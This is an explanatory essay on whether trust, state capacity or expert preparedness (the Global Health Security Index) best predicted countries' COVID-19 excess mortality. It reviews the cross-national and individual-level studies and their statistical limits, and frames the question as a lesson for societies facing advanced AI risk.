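# Institutional Trust, State Capacity and Expertise as Predictors of How Societies Respond to AI Risk

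## The three explanations and how they are measured

Researchers in public health, political science and economics have tried to predict which countries will cope well with large, fast-moving dangers. Most of their predictions are based on how much people trust each other and their institutions, how well the state can carry out its decisions, or how much specialist knowledge its leaders can draw on. COVID-19 tested all three explanations in nearly every country at once, and the results did not match the best-known ranking of countries at the time.

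Shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second, Mongolia 46th and Vietnam 50th. Between mid-February 2020 and mid-February 2021, the United States had about 623,100 more deaths than expected without the pandemic, the most among the 40 industrialised countries compared in *Lessons learned and lessons missed*. England and Wales came third, with 102,100. Mongolia had fewer deaths over 2020 and 2021 than past trends implied, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*.

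Large countries have large totals, so comparing them per head is fairer. The table sets the 2019 ranking beside *The Economist*'s estimates for seven countries, as reproduced in *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Estimated excess deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 3,010 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 2,210 |
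| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 10 |
| Canada | 5 | 75.3 | 680 |
| Germany | 14 | 66.0 | 1,350 |
| Brazil | 22 | 59.7 | 3,150 |
| New Zealand | 35 (tied) | 54.0 | −500 |

A country's rank gives little guidance about how well or badly it did. The ranking was not simply reversed, since Australia came fourth and did very well, and Brazil, the second-lowest of the seven, did worst.

The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* responded to the index's critics in April 2020. It argues that a high score never meant a country was ready, and that capacity helps only if leaders use it. It also points out that the United States ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. The defence is reasonable, but it leaves open how a country with those two results could rank first overall.

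The same question now arises for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. People may misuse these systems, for instance to break into computer networks or help make a weapon. A system may also fail by accident in work that others depend on, or act against its operators' intentions in ways they do not notice or cannot stop. People who study these risks look to pandemics for guidance because in both cases harm can cross borders faster than legislatures can respond, governments must act on expert advice while evidence is limited, and protection depends partly on what millions of people and firms choose to do. The comparison is limited because a virus has no developer for regulators to inspect, and because statisticians can count pandemic deaths but nobody has settled what to count for AI.

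### Trust

Interpersonal trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. The usual measure comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of opinion surveys in many countries. Interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" (quoted in Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly*). A country's score is the share of respondents who choose the first answer. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) reports a similar survey of 25 countries, in which 83% of Swedish adults chose the trusting answer, compared with 55% of Americans and 14% of Turks.

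"Most people" is vague. One respondent may be thinking of neighbours and another of strangers in the capital. The World Values Survey also asks about people whom respondents know personally, people they meet for the first time and foreigners, and *UK public among most trusting in world*, by the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports these answers separately. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which compared 177 countries and territories, used only the general question. The answers can also change quickly, although many researchers treat trust as a deep national trait. Pew Research Center found that the trusting share in Indonesia rose from 41% to 53% in a single year. Trust is also linked to national income, with a median trusting share of 59% in the high-income countries Pew surveyed and 27% in the middle-income ones.

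Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as the government, courts, health authorities or regulators. To measure trust in government, Bollyky and colleagues combined a question on confidence in the national government from the Gallup World Poll with a similar one from the World Values Survey. They used principal component analysis, which reduces several related measures to the one score that captures most of what they have in common, and filled in estimates for countries with missing answers.

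The resulting measure is usable but imprecise. A citizen who despises the ruling party but follows the health ministry's advice will probably count as distrustful. Under a repressive government, some respondents may not feel free to answer honestly. And because the surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, some respondents may have been judging how their government was handling the pandemic, when their trust is supposed to predict the response to it.

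### State capacity and expertise

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, information, law and enforcement. Administrative capacity is the part that lies in the civil service and agencies, and consists of competent staff, working procedures and delivery. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research to the public, warns against treating state capacity as a single, unified thing, because it varies between functions of the state and over time. For example, a government may collect taxes efficiently but be unable to run a testing programme.

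Researchers nevertheless tend to use one number, the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. It combines perceptions of public services, the civil service, the making and delivery of policy, and the credibility of the government's decisions. It therefore measures reputation, and raters may be swayed by a country's wealth or its latest success. The Economics Observatory notes that since 2005 the United Kingdom's score has fallen by 0.65 and Afghanistan's by 0.54, but few people would conclude that the British state lost more working capacity than the Afghan one. A score for the whole state also does not show whether a particular health agency can trace contacts or a particular regulator can hire engineers.

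Expertise here means the specialist knowledge available to decision-makers and the plans and advice built on it. It has no dedicated measure, but the GHS Index comes closest. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the general risk environment. Some questions cover trained people. Cameron and colleagues found, for example, that only 19% of countries could show at least one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 inhabitants. An alternative is the World Health Organization (WHO) Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts review a country's own assessment, but participation is voluntary and only about half of eligible countries had completed one by 2021.

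That last figure comes from *A Review and Future Directions for Global Public Health Security Assessment Tools* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also lists the faults of the GHS Index. The index's compilers used only public information, which lowers the scores of poorer countries that have plans but do not publish them. They gave all six categories equal weight without evidence that they matter equally, and they took a single snapshot, at the end of July 2019.

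Rose, Paterra and colleagues, some of whom built the Global Health Security Index, compare it to a fire inspection in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security Index*. An inspector can check that a building's alarms work and that it holds evacuation drills, but it is hard to measure in advance whether the occupants will leave when the alarm sounds.

A further difficulty is that the index's risk category already includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government, so a score that many writers treat as a measure of preparation also slightly reflects capacity and trust. The GHS Index's *Methodology* explains that the 2021 edition drew on wider data about governance and public trust after COVID-19. This may well make the index a better guide to preparedness, but it also makes it harder to use the index to test the three explanations against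 one another.

### What counts as a good outcome

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor measure for comparing countries. A death is counted only if somebody tests the patient or recognises the disease, and then certifies it as the cause. States that test more therefore count more of their deaths, so a competent health service can look worse than one that barely functions. A researcher who relied on reported deaths might wrongly conclude that better health services cause more deaths. Rose and colleagues rejected reported cases and deaths because the ability to record them is itself part of a country's capacity.

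Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, avoids the problem. It includes unrecognised COVID-19 deaths as well as people who died because hospitals were full. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts the world total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, against 5.42 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The ratio of excess to reported deaths varied widely by country, from about 1 in Tunisia to 12 in Egypt and more than 20 in Algeria.

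Researchers often express excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, a measure called the P-score. If 100 deaths were expected in a country and 140 occurred, its P-score is 40%.

Excess deaths depend on an estimate of how many people would have died without a pandemic, and the choice of model can change that estimate a lot. The WHO team first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany, then 122,000 after dropping a questionable correction to the earlier data and fitting a simpler trend. Only 100 countries had monthly national death records, and for most of the rest the team had to predict deaths from other information. Msemburi and colleagues warn against ranking countries on such figures.

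Other teams also disagree with each other. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) compared four sets of estimates and concluded that those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, are best treated as an outlier because they were so much higher than the others. For Denmark, they were up to ten times as high. Bollyky and colleagues based their study on the institute's data, though they also repeated the analysis without its correction for uncounted deaths.

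Age complicates every comparison because COVID-19 was far deadlier for older people. Germany and Iran each had about 83 million people in 2019, but Germany had almost 2.5 times as many deaths in a normal year because its population was older. Age standardisation corrects for this by applying each country's death rate in each age group to one common population. When Madden did this, Italy's excess mortality fell by about a quarter, but the order of the countries hardly changed. This suggests that age does little to distort the ranking of the mostly European countries in the sample, whose age profiles are fairly similar, but it could matter more in a comparison of Italy with Uganda.

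A death rate also combines how well a country prevents infections with how well it keeps infected people alive, so Bollyky and colleagues measured the two separately. Infections per head reflect behaviour and public policy. The infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, reflects age, underlying health and medical care. After the researchers adjusted for age, climate, income and other background conditions, Taiwan and Vietnam had few infections but high fatality ratios, while Qatar had many infections but a low fatality ratio. Measuring the two separately requires more modelling because most infections went unrecorded. The researchers inferred infections from deaths, hospital counts and reported cases, and calibrated their estimates against surveys of antibodies in people's blood. An error in the death figures therefore carries over into the infection estimates.

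### Correlation, confounding and variation explained

Two measures correlate when high values of one tend to go with high, or with low, values of the other. Take four invented countries:

| Country | Income | People who trust others | Excess deaths (P-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poor | 20% | 18% |
| B | Poor | 30% | 22% |
| C | Rich | 60% | 4% |
| D | Rich | 70% | 8% |

The average P-score is 13. The squared distances of the countries from that average add up to 212, which is the variation to be explained. Their squared distances from the straight line that best predicts deaths from trust add up to only 53, a quarter of that total. A statistician would therefore say that trust "explains" the other 75% of the variation (R² = 0.75).

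"Explains" here describes a statistical association, which may not be causal. In the example, rich countries have both more trust and fewer deaths, but within each income group, the more trusting country did worse. Splitting the countries into rich and poor accounts for 92% of the variation without using trust. Income is a confounder, a third factor that produces or hides a correlation between two others. In real data, the share of variation explained is usually much smaller. The Economics Observatory reports an R² of 0.29 between government effectiveness and excess mortality, and 0.15 for income per head.

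Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found the same pattern in 59 real countries. Across all of them, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, because advanced economies had both higher scores and lower excess mortality. However, splitting the sample left fewer countries in each group, which makes any link harder to detect, and the scores came from the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared when the pandemic was well under way.

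Confounding can also hide a real effect. Rich states with capable health services tend to have old populations. Age raises the number of deaths while good care lowers it, so a raw comparison may show no effect. The standard remedy is to adjust for the third factor, but this can remove part of the effect being measured. If trust between people helps a country grow rich, and wealth then pays for better hospitals, a researcher who adjusts for income leaves out the benefit that trust produced through wealth.

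## The case for trust

A government fighting an epidemic can close shops and send inspectors to check, but it can't easily make sure that someone with a cough stays at home, names everyone they met last week or turns up for a vaccination. Researchers who think trust made the difference during COVID-19 therefore argue that much of the response depended on what people did when nobody was checking, and that people cooperated more when they trusted each other and the authorities.

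### Why an epidemic calls for trust

In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each person does better by leaving the effort to others. Harring, Jagers and Löfgren (2021), in *COVID-19*, classify the pandemic as such a problem, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and biodiversity loss.

In an invented town of 1,000 people, staying at home for a month costs each person £100 and spares each of the other 999 harm worth 20 pence. If everyone stays at home, each person pays £100 and receives protection worth £199.80. But anyone who goes out while the rest stay at home keeps the £100 and receives the same protection, which economists call free-riding. *The Role of Collectivism–Individualism in Attitudes Toward Compliance and Psychological Responses* points out that the most comfortable position in a pandemic is to ignore the rules while everyone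 else follows them.

The argument depends on people who are willing to do their share as long as others do theirs. They stay at home if they expect most of the town to do the same, but if they expect to be the only ones, they go out, and the expectation comes true. More trust would not change the behaviour of a completely selfish person, who would go out whatever the neighbours did. Scientific American's *Trust Is The Key to Fighting the Pandemic* also concludes that people who doubt that others will follow the rules are unlikely to follow them either.

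*Attachment in the time of COVID-19* treats trust in the authorities as a separate route. Few people can check for themselves whether a mask works or a vaccine is safe. In *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023) explain that political scientists regard trust as a mental shortcut. Someone who trusts the health ministry can accept its advice without studying the evidence, so trust helps only if the advice is good. The shortcut should matter most when the advice requires sacrifices and its benefits are uncertain, as in 2020.

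How much each kind of trust matters probably depends on what the authorities are asking people to do. Distancing is a burden on the person who does it, while much of the benefit goes to others, so people's expectations of their neighbours should matter a lot. Testing and contact tracing require people to give the state information about themselves. Someone who reports an infection may lose two weeks' wages and have to name friends, and will want to know what officials do with the information. Vaccination protects the recipient as well as others, which leaves less reason to free-ride, so the decision depends mainly on whether people believe the vaccine is safe and works.

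### Infections in 177 countries

The best-known evidence for trust comes from a study that Bollyky and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in April 2022 as the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators. They first estimated how many infections each country would have had between January 2020 and September 2021 under average background conditions, adjusting for season, altitude, population density, income per head and probable earlier exposure to related viruses. They inferred this exposure from the number of local bat species that carry such viruses. They adjusted the infection-fatality ratio for age, which alone accounted for 47% of the differences between countries, and then for factors such as obesity, smoking, air pollution and cancer.

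Bollyky and colleagues next tested 28 national characteristics against the adjusted figures, with a separate regression for each. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, 28 characteristics with no connection to infections would still yield 1.4 false positives on average. They therefore divided 5% by 28 and accepted only results that chance would produce less than 0.18% of the time.

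Both kinds of trust passed this stricter test for infections. The brackets in the table give 95% uncertainty intervals.

| | Trust in government | Interpersonal trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in infections explained | 7.4% (5.4–9.6) | 16.5% (12.3–19.5) |
| Fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level | 12.9% (5.7–17.8) | 40.3% (24.3–51.4) |

The second row comes from a thought experiment. Denmark was at about the 75th percentile for trust among the countries measured. The researchers raised every country with less trust to that level and used the regression to estimate how many infections would have followed. The estimate is valid only if trust itself causes the difference, and the researchers state that condition whenever they give the figures. In an essay for the World Economic Forum (2022), one of them left it out and wrote that countries with high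 trust slowed the virus most effectively and ultimately saved lives.

Trusting countries had fewer infections, but the study found no link between either kind of trust and the share of infected people who died (the infection-fatality ratio) once the researchers had adjusted for age and health. This fits the theory fairly well, since trust is supposed to work by changing how people behave.

Government effectiveness had no significant link with infections or the fatality ratio, though supporters of administrative capacity dispute this result. State fragility, electoral democracy, populism, economic inequality and trust in science also had no significant link with either outcome. The Global Health Security Index and the WHO's Joint External Evaluation predicted neither outcome, even when the researchers tested their components separately. Among the governance measures, only low corruption was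 associated with fewer infections, and the link was weaker than for trust.

To see how trust might work, Bollyky and colleagues looked at vaccination and distancing. They measured vaccination by the share of people who had received at least one dose by the end of September 2021, and included only upper-middle-income and high-income countries because many poorer ones could not get enough vaccine. Coverage was higher where people trusted each other, where they trusted the government and where corruption was low. The researchers measured distancing by the largest fall in movement recorded by smartphones. Of these three factors, only low corruption was associated with a larger fall.

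Vaccines cannot fully explain the link between trust and infections, because the link was already present in the period up to 15 October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination. The smartphone data do not show that trusting populations stayed at home more. People in those populations may have worn masks, isolated when ill or kept their distance while still moving around, none of which a phone's location would reveal. Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify how trust had affected infections in the first ten months.

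The researchers list other limits. They compared whole countries and did not design the study to find causes. They tested the 28 characteristics one at a time because many overlap and many countries lacked data, so the trust results cover only the countries with trust surveys. Interpersonal trust was lowest where inequality and corruption were high, and separate regressions cannot show which of the three matters. The researchers could not explain about 61% of the variation in infections, and that figure assumes the two kinds of trust are independent.

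### Other comparisons of countries

In *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid* (Dolan, 2022), the economist Ed Dolan uses one regression to compare the *Lancet* study's adjusted infection rates with several overlapping characteristics of up to 152 countries: interpersonal trust, trust in government, low corruption, inequality and national income. Interpersonal trust and low corruption were still associated with fewer infections. Trust in government was not, at least in this first analysis, although Dolan returned to it later while making a case for state capacity.

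A comparison of deaths gives the opposite result. Adamecz-Völgyi and Szabó-Morvai (2021), in *Confidence in public institutions is critical in containing the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined people's confidence in the government, parliament, political parties, courts, police and press into a single score. They compared it with deaths up to March 2021, when mass vaccination had barely started. Their main model covered 55 countries and adjusted for income, age, health, democracy, hospital resources and other conditions. Confidence one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between the United States and Finland, was associated with 56% fewer reported COVID-19 deaths per head. Trust in other people had no significant link with deaths in the same model.

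Adamecz-Völgyi and Szabó-Morvai also tested whether confidence merely reflects good public services. If it did, it should predict other outcomes those services affect, but it predicted neither breast cancer survival nor the size of the prison population. This check is useful, though it covers only two outcomes. The use of reported deaths is a more serious weakness. When they used excess deaths instead, the link pointed in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

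Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that trust between people and trust in institutions were both associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries. Researchers disagree on which is the better predictor, and the answer seems to depend on the countries, the outcome and the other variables in the model. The two are hard to separate in samples of this size because countries with high levels of one tend to have high levels of the other.

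*The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality* (da Silva, Novaes and colleagues, 2024) is nominally the broadest study, covering 213 countries, but missing data left only 81 to 107 in the main regressions. It defines social cohesion as how connected people are and how much they trust and support each other, and measures it with ten indicators, from trust in politicians to social safety nets. The study used a stepwise procedure to choose predictors, keeping a variable in the final model only if it was statistically significant alongside the others.

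Higher trust in politicians, as surveyed in 2017 and 2018, was associated with fewer excess deaths from January 2020 to December 2021. But trust dropped out of the models for deaths up to December 2020 and up to December 2022. Stronger social safety nets instead predicted fewer deaths in the first case, and a more equal distribution of resources did in the second. Because all three periods start in January 2020, a large and steady effect of trust should appear in all of them. Stepwise selection often produces this kind of inconsistency when predictors are correlated.

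Da Silva and colleagues reused the adjusted infection rates from the *Lancet* study and found no link with trust in politicians or with social capital, a score that partly reflects trust between people. None of their indicators predicted the infection-fatality ratio, which agrees with Bollyky and colleagues. The clearest support for trust in da Silva and colleagues' study is that trust in politicians correlated with the number of vaccine doses given per head (0.41 across 136 countries). However, they did not adjust this correlation for national income, and rich countries bought most of the early supply.

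*Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust* (Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer, 2022) measured how quickly COVID-19 cases and deaths fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries. Cases and deaths fell faster where people trusted each other more. Every country where more than 40% of people said that most others can be trusted brought new cases and deaths down almost completely after a peak. Several countries with less trust did too, so high trust was not necessary.

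Trust may have had different effects in the first weeks of the pandemic. According to McGill University's *Study of 84 countries links social trust and belonging to COVID-19 mortality*, which summarises research on 30-day death rates, confidence in public institutions was associated with fewer deaths, but trust in other people and membership of groups were associated with more. Min (2020), in *Does social trust slow down or speed up the transmission of COVID-19?*, found that infections reached their first peak sooner in countries with high social trust. Min suggests that people there may have cooperated quickly and ended the wave early, or may have felt safe with one another and spread the virus faster. Governments may also play a part. Devine and colleagues cite evidence that governments in trusting countries relied on recommendations for longer and imposed hard restrictions later, which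 led to more deaths.

### How trusting people behaved

None of these comparisons shows whether the people who followed the rules were the ones who trusted. That requires data on individuals, which Devine and colleagues gathered in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results. They searched for studies up to August 2021 and found 67 usable ones, with 426 effect sizes based on nearly 1.5 million observations. They converted each effect size to a correlation and averaged the correlations, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

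Political trust had an average correlation of 0.11 with compliance (following rules or official advice), 0.10 with vaccination (willingness and uptake), and −0.23 with belief in conspiracy theories. Its correlation with how serious or risky people thought COVID-19 was could not be distinguished from zero. Devine and colleagues describe these effects as small to moderate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so trust explains only about 1% of the variation between people in compliance or vaccination.

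Trust explains 1% of the variation between people but up to 16.5% of the variation between countries, partly because a national average smooths out much of what makes one person more careful than another, such as age, job or temperament. Infections also multiply, so a small change in behaviour can make a big difference to the total. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, 100 new cases become about 259 after ten rounds of infection, but at 0.9 they shrink to about 35. National trust scores may also reflect low corruption, equality and other advantages that trusting countries tend to share, rather than trust alone, and the individual data cannot rule this out.

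They also provide little evidence about interpersonal trust, the stronger predictor in the *Lancet* study. *Trust, trust repair, and public health* reviews 154 reports in which trust was the predictor. Of these, 110 looked at trust in government. Only eight related general trust in other people to vaccination, and eight related it to preventive measures such as distancing.

The evidence on distancing is mixed. A large cross-country survey, *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, found that people with more trust in their government's handling of the pandemic were more likely to wash their hands often, avoid crowds and isolate themselves. The OECD reports that communities with higher interpersonal trust adopted containment measures faster and had fewer cases. In Switzerland, though, trust seems to have reduced distancing. *Coronagraben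 in Switzerland* found that during the national lockdown, visits to shops and leisure venues fell by 7 percentage points less in high-trust cantons than elsewhere. The paper suggests that people who expected others to behave responsibly saw less danger in going out.

If that is right, trust in other people can weaken the motive for distancing as well as strengthen it. The University of Copenhagen's *Trust hardly makes us careless and complacent in crisis situations* describes a Danish study that tested this idea with data from the spring lockdown of 2020. People who trusted others said they complied slightly less than average, but the participants' diaries of their daily activities showed no clear negative effect of trust. This difference matters for the whole field because nearly all the data in the meta-analysis by Devine and colleagues consist of what people said about themselves.

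For testing and tracing, the best evidence again comes from Adamecz-Völgyi and Szabó-Morvai. They found no sign that people in countries with more confidence in institutions reduced their movements more. But the link between confidence and deaths was about twice as strong in countries that carried out comprehensive contact tracing. They think people who trust the authorities are more willing to give them names and personal details, which would also explain how trust could reduce infections without keeping more people at home. This evidence is indirect, because they did not observe how people responded to contact tracers.

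Bollyky and colleagues also cite the Ebola epidemic in West Africa to support their argument. Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and identify the sick. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams working with the WHO made people more willing to take part in vaccine trials. In both countries, people whom residents already trusted did work that officials could not easily have done by force.

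The individual-level evidence is most consistent across regions for vaccination, where Devine and colleagues found similar correlations with trust everywhere they had data. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe and close to zero elsewhere. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that it may reflect culture, the politics of the pandemic or the small number of studies outside North America and Europe. They had no observations from Africa.

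### Whom people trust

Averages for political trust hide differences between institutions. Devine and colleagues found that trust in government correlated more strongly with compliance (0.12) than with vaccination (0.07), while trust in public health authorities correlated more strongly with vaccination (0.18) than with compliance (0.06, not significant). This makes sense if people look to the government for rules and to health experts for medical advice. Devine and colleagues conclude that health authorities should lead public communication about vaccines and that governments should lead communication about rules. In an American survey reported in PsyPost's *Mistrust of public institutions is a stronger predictor of vaccine hesitancy*, 49% of people who distrusted public health institutions had been vaccinated, compared with 72% of the whole sample.

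Devine and colleagues found no significant link, on average, between trust in the leader in office and any of the outcomes, and *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* reports much the same from an international survey. In the United States, people who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply or accept vaccination and more likely to believe conspiracy theories, while trust in other American institutions generally had the opposite effect. The shortcut theory predicts this, because people who rely on a leader's judgement will follow it whether the leader encourages or discourages compliance. A country can therefore have high trust and still respond badly.

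Carl LeVan and James Bryan examined the divide more systematically in *A Cross-National Analysis of Trust and Support for Pandemic Response Measures* (2025). They separated trust in institutions under partisan control from trust in nonpartisan ones. Their data came from the regional opinion surveys Eurobarometer, Afrobarometer and Arab Barometer, and covered 57 countries, including African countries missing from the meta-analysis.

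People with more trust in either kind of institution were more likely to support pandemic restrictions and be willing to get vaccinated. The strength of the link varied considerably between and within countries. Like most researchers in this area, LeVan and Bryan measured attitudes, and someone who supports a lockdown in a survey may not follow it.

They also found that governing politicians in both democracies and autocracies widely used the pandemic for political ends. American University, LeVan's own institution, summarizes the study in *A Cross-National Analysis of Trust and Support for Pandemic Response Measures* (2025) and reports the researchers' main worry, that when politicians push their own account of events through neutral institutions, people come to distrust scientific authority as well. A government that uses its health agency to defend its record may therefore discredit the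 one body its opponents would still have listened to about vaccines.

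## The case for administrative capacity

Researchers who favour administrative capacity as an explanation argue that good advice and public trust save few lives unless the state can also deliver health services. Someone who follows advice to get tested needs a test nearby and a laboratory that returns the result while it still matters. Contact tracers need training, phone numbers and legal powers. Vaccination requires refrigeration, appointments and records of who has had which dose.

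### How capacity should save lives

Some people cannot afford to stay at home. Bosancianu, Dionne and colleagues (2020), in *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, point out that informal workers who cannot store food may have to go out every day, even when the rules forbid it. A government that wants them to stay in has to know who they are and get money to them within days. A country without population registers or a payment system cannot easily do that, even if its leaders want to and its people are willing to cooperate.

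A state also has to deal with people who do not want to cooperate. In the invented town described earlier, staying at home for a month cost each person £100, and a completely selfish person went out however much the neighbours trusted each other. Suppose the town now fines rule-breakers £600. If inspectors catch one in four of them, going out costs £150 on average, and the selfish person stays at home. If inspectors catch only one in twenty, the same fine makes going out cost £30 on average, and the selfish person still goes out.

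Gisselquist and Vaccaro (2021) argue in general terms in *COVID-19 and the state* that a state that cannot punish free-riders cannot credibly enforce its policies. Enforcement must also be even. If the police leave well-connected businesses alone, people who were willing to do their share as long as others did will see that some are not doing theirs.

Gisselquist and Vaccaro also expect officials hired on merit to make better decisions in a crisis. By contrast, research reviewed by Bosancianu and colleagues suggests that corruption raises the price of health services, lowers their quality and reduces the revenue that pays for them.

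A state needs more than staff and money. *State capacity impact on COVID-19 mortality in Brazil* distinguishes a state's technical and administrative resources from its working relations with other public bodies and with groups outside government. A ministry with thousands of contact tracers still depends on hospitals, local councils and employers to pass on information.

Before testing the argument for capacity, Bosancianu and colleagues give reasons why it might matter less in a pandemic than in other crises. A capable government can carry out a bad policy efficiently, and in early 2020 nobody was sure which policies were good. Keeping people at home requires their compliance but not especially complex administration. A weak state with poor roads and few international flights may also be partly cut off from the virus, at least at first.

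### The first comparisons

In June 2020, Bosancianu and colleagues found that effective government and both kinds of trust were associated with fewer reported COVID-19 deaths per head, after adjusting for other differences between countries. They adjusted for the share of people over 65, life expectancy, respiratory disease, health spending and the quality of disease reporting. These five factors together accounted for 57% of the differences in reported deaths between countries. Before the adjustment, countries with effective governments had reported more deaths, which seemed to refute the case for capacity.

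| | Change in deaths per head (log scale) for a one-standard-deviation increase | Probability of a link this strong by chance | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.25 | 10% | 143 |
| Interpersonal trust | −0.17 | 12% | 93 |
| Institutional trust | −0.08 | 33% | 65 |

Bosancianu and colleagues concluded that state capacity seemed to matter more than whether governments were accountable to their citizens. The table gives that conclusion only weak support, since none of the three results reaches the usual 5% threshold and each comes from a different set of countries. The paper also prints identical estimates for 1 April and 31 May, although its text describes changes between the two dates, so at least one set is probably wrong. The researchers counted institutional trust as part of state capacity, on the grounds that a government can do more when people believe in it,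 so their conclusion does not mean that capacity mattered more than trust in government.

In a study for UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute in Helsinki, Gisselquist and Vaccaro scored countries separately on state authority (control of force and the ability to keep order), state capacity (the ability to carry out policies and provide basic services) and state legitimacy (the population's acceptance of the state's rule). They compared these scores with COVID-19 deaths reported by 15 November 2020, before any mass vaccination.

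In the raw figures, more capable states again had more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.53. They also tested far more (0.79), so they detected more of the deaths they had. The link between capacity and deaths reversed when Gisselquist and Vaccaro adjusted for testing, income, population density, the share of people over 65 and world region, using the 96 countries with complete data. A country that scored 0.1 higher on a capacity scale from 0 to 1 had about 42% fewer reported deaths per head than an otherwise similar country. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from 17% to 59%. A second measure of capacity, from the Fragile States Index, gave a similar result.

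Authority had a weaker link with deaths, which disappeared after the adjustment for region, and legitimacy had no link. Gisselquist and Vaccaro do not find the result for legitimacy surprising, because they expect legitimacy to work indirectly, by making it easier for the state to enforce rules and provide services. But they tested legitimacy without holding capacity constant, so an indirect benefit should still have appeared in the results, though it may have been too small to detect in 96 countries.

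The study also gives a clue about how capacity worked. More capable states did not adopt stricter rules, and they tended to wait longer after their fifth confirmed case before closing schools (a correlation of 0.58). Singapore waited more than two months, while most of the least capable states closed their schools before they had five cases. Weak states may have acted early because they feared what an outbreak would do, or because the virus reached them later and they could copy others.

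If capable states had fewer deaths without stricter rules, they may have carried out their policies better. Taiwan kept deaths low without a lockdown, and New Zealand did so with a strict one. Gisselquist and Vaccaro could not test this explanation directly, because their data show which policies governments adopted but not whether they enforced them.

The main weakness of both studies is that they use reported deaths. Adjusting for testing helps, but a capable state is supposed to test, so the adjustment may remove part of the benefit the researchers wanted to measure.

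### Capable or merely rich?

Capable states are usually rich, and wealth could protect people in other ways, for example through larger homes or jobs they can do from home. The Niskanen Center, the American think tank that published Dolan's regressions, tried to separate the effects of state capacity and wealth in a later commentary on 152 countries. Its measure of state capacity combines administration, security and public finances, and correlates at 0.87 with income per head.

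The commentary found no significant simple correlation between capacity and infections or deaths. It argues that opposing effects cancel out, because capable states have better health services but also have older populations and count their deaths more fully. It also found that, across all 152 countries, those with more capacity than their income would predict did not have fewer deaths than expected from their health services, age structure and reporting.

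Some regions fit the theory better. In East Asia and the Pacific, capacity was a quarter of a standard deviation above what income predicts, and excess mortality was 0.91 standard deviations below its predicted level. Latin America had less capacity than expected and more deaths. Eastern Europe had slightly more capacity than expected but also more deaths, which the commentary tentatively attributes to low trust. These regional patterns are weak evidence because they were picked out after a null result for the whole world, and because East Asia and Latin America differ in many other ways.

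### Excess deaths adjusted for age

The strongest cross-national evidence for capacity comes from *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), which compared 183 countries using excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 instead of reported deaths. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, and they mainly wanted to find out whether it had failed as badly as critics said.

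They also needed to adjust for age, but only 22 countries had published the detailed death rates that the usual method requires. Ledesma and colleagues therefore applied one country's death rates, those of the United States, to every other country's population. This gives the number of deaths a country would have had if its people had died at American rates. Dividing actual excess deaths by that number gives the comparative mortality ratio (CMR):

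CMR = D ÷ (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ)

D is the number of excess deaths in the country being studied. For the youngest age group, u₁ is the American COVID-19 death rate and p₁ is the number of people of that age in the country, and so on up to the oldest group. A ratio above 1 means more people died than would be expected from American rates.

Take two invented countries with 10 million people each, and some invented American death rates:

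| Age | American deaths per 1,000 people | People in older country | Expected deaths | People in younger country | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.2 | 7.0 million | 1,400 | 9.0 million | 1,800 |
| 50–69 | 3 | 2.0 million | 6,000 | 0.8 million | 2,400 |
| 70 and over | 20 | 1.0 million | 20,000 | 0.2 million | 4,000 |
| All ages | | 10.0 million | 27,400 | 10.0 million | 8,200 |

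Suppose each country had 41,100 excess deaths. Per head, they did equally badly. But the older country's ratio is 41,100 ÷ 27,400, or 1.5, and the younger country's is 41,100 ÷ 8,200, or about 5. The younger country did much worse, because it had as many excess deaths with far fewer people at an age when COVID-19 was very dangerous.

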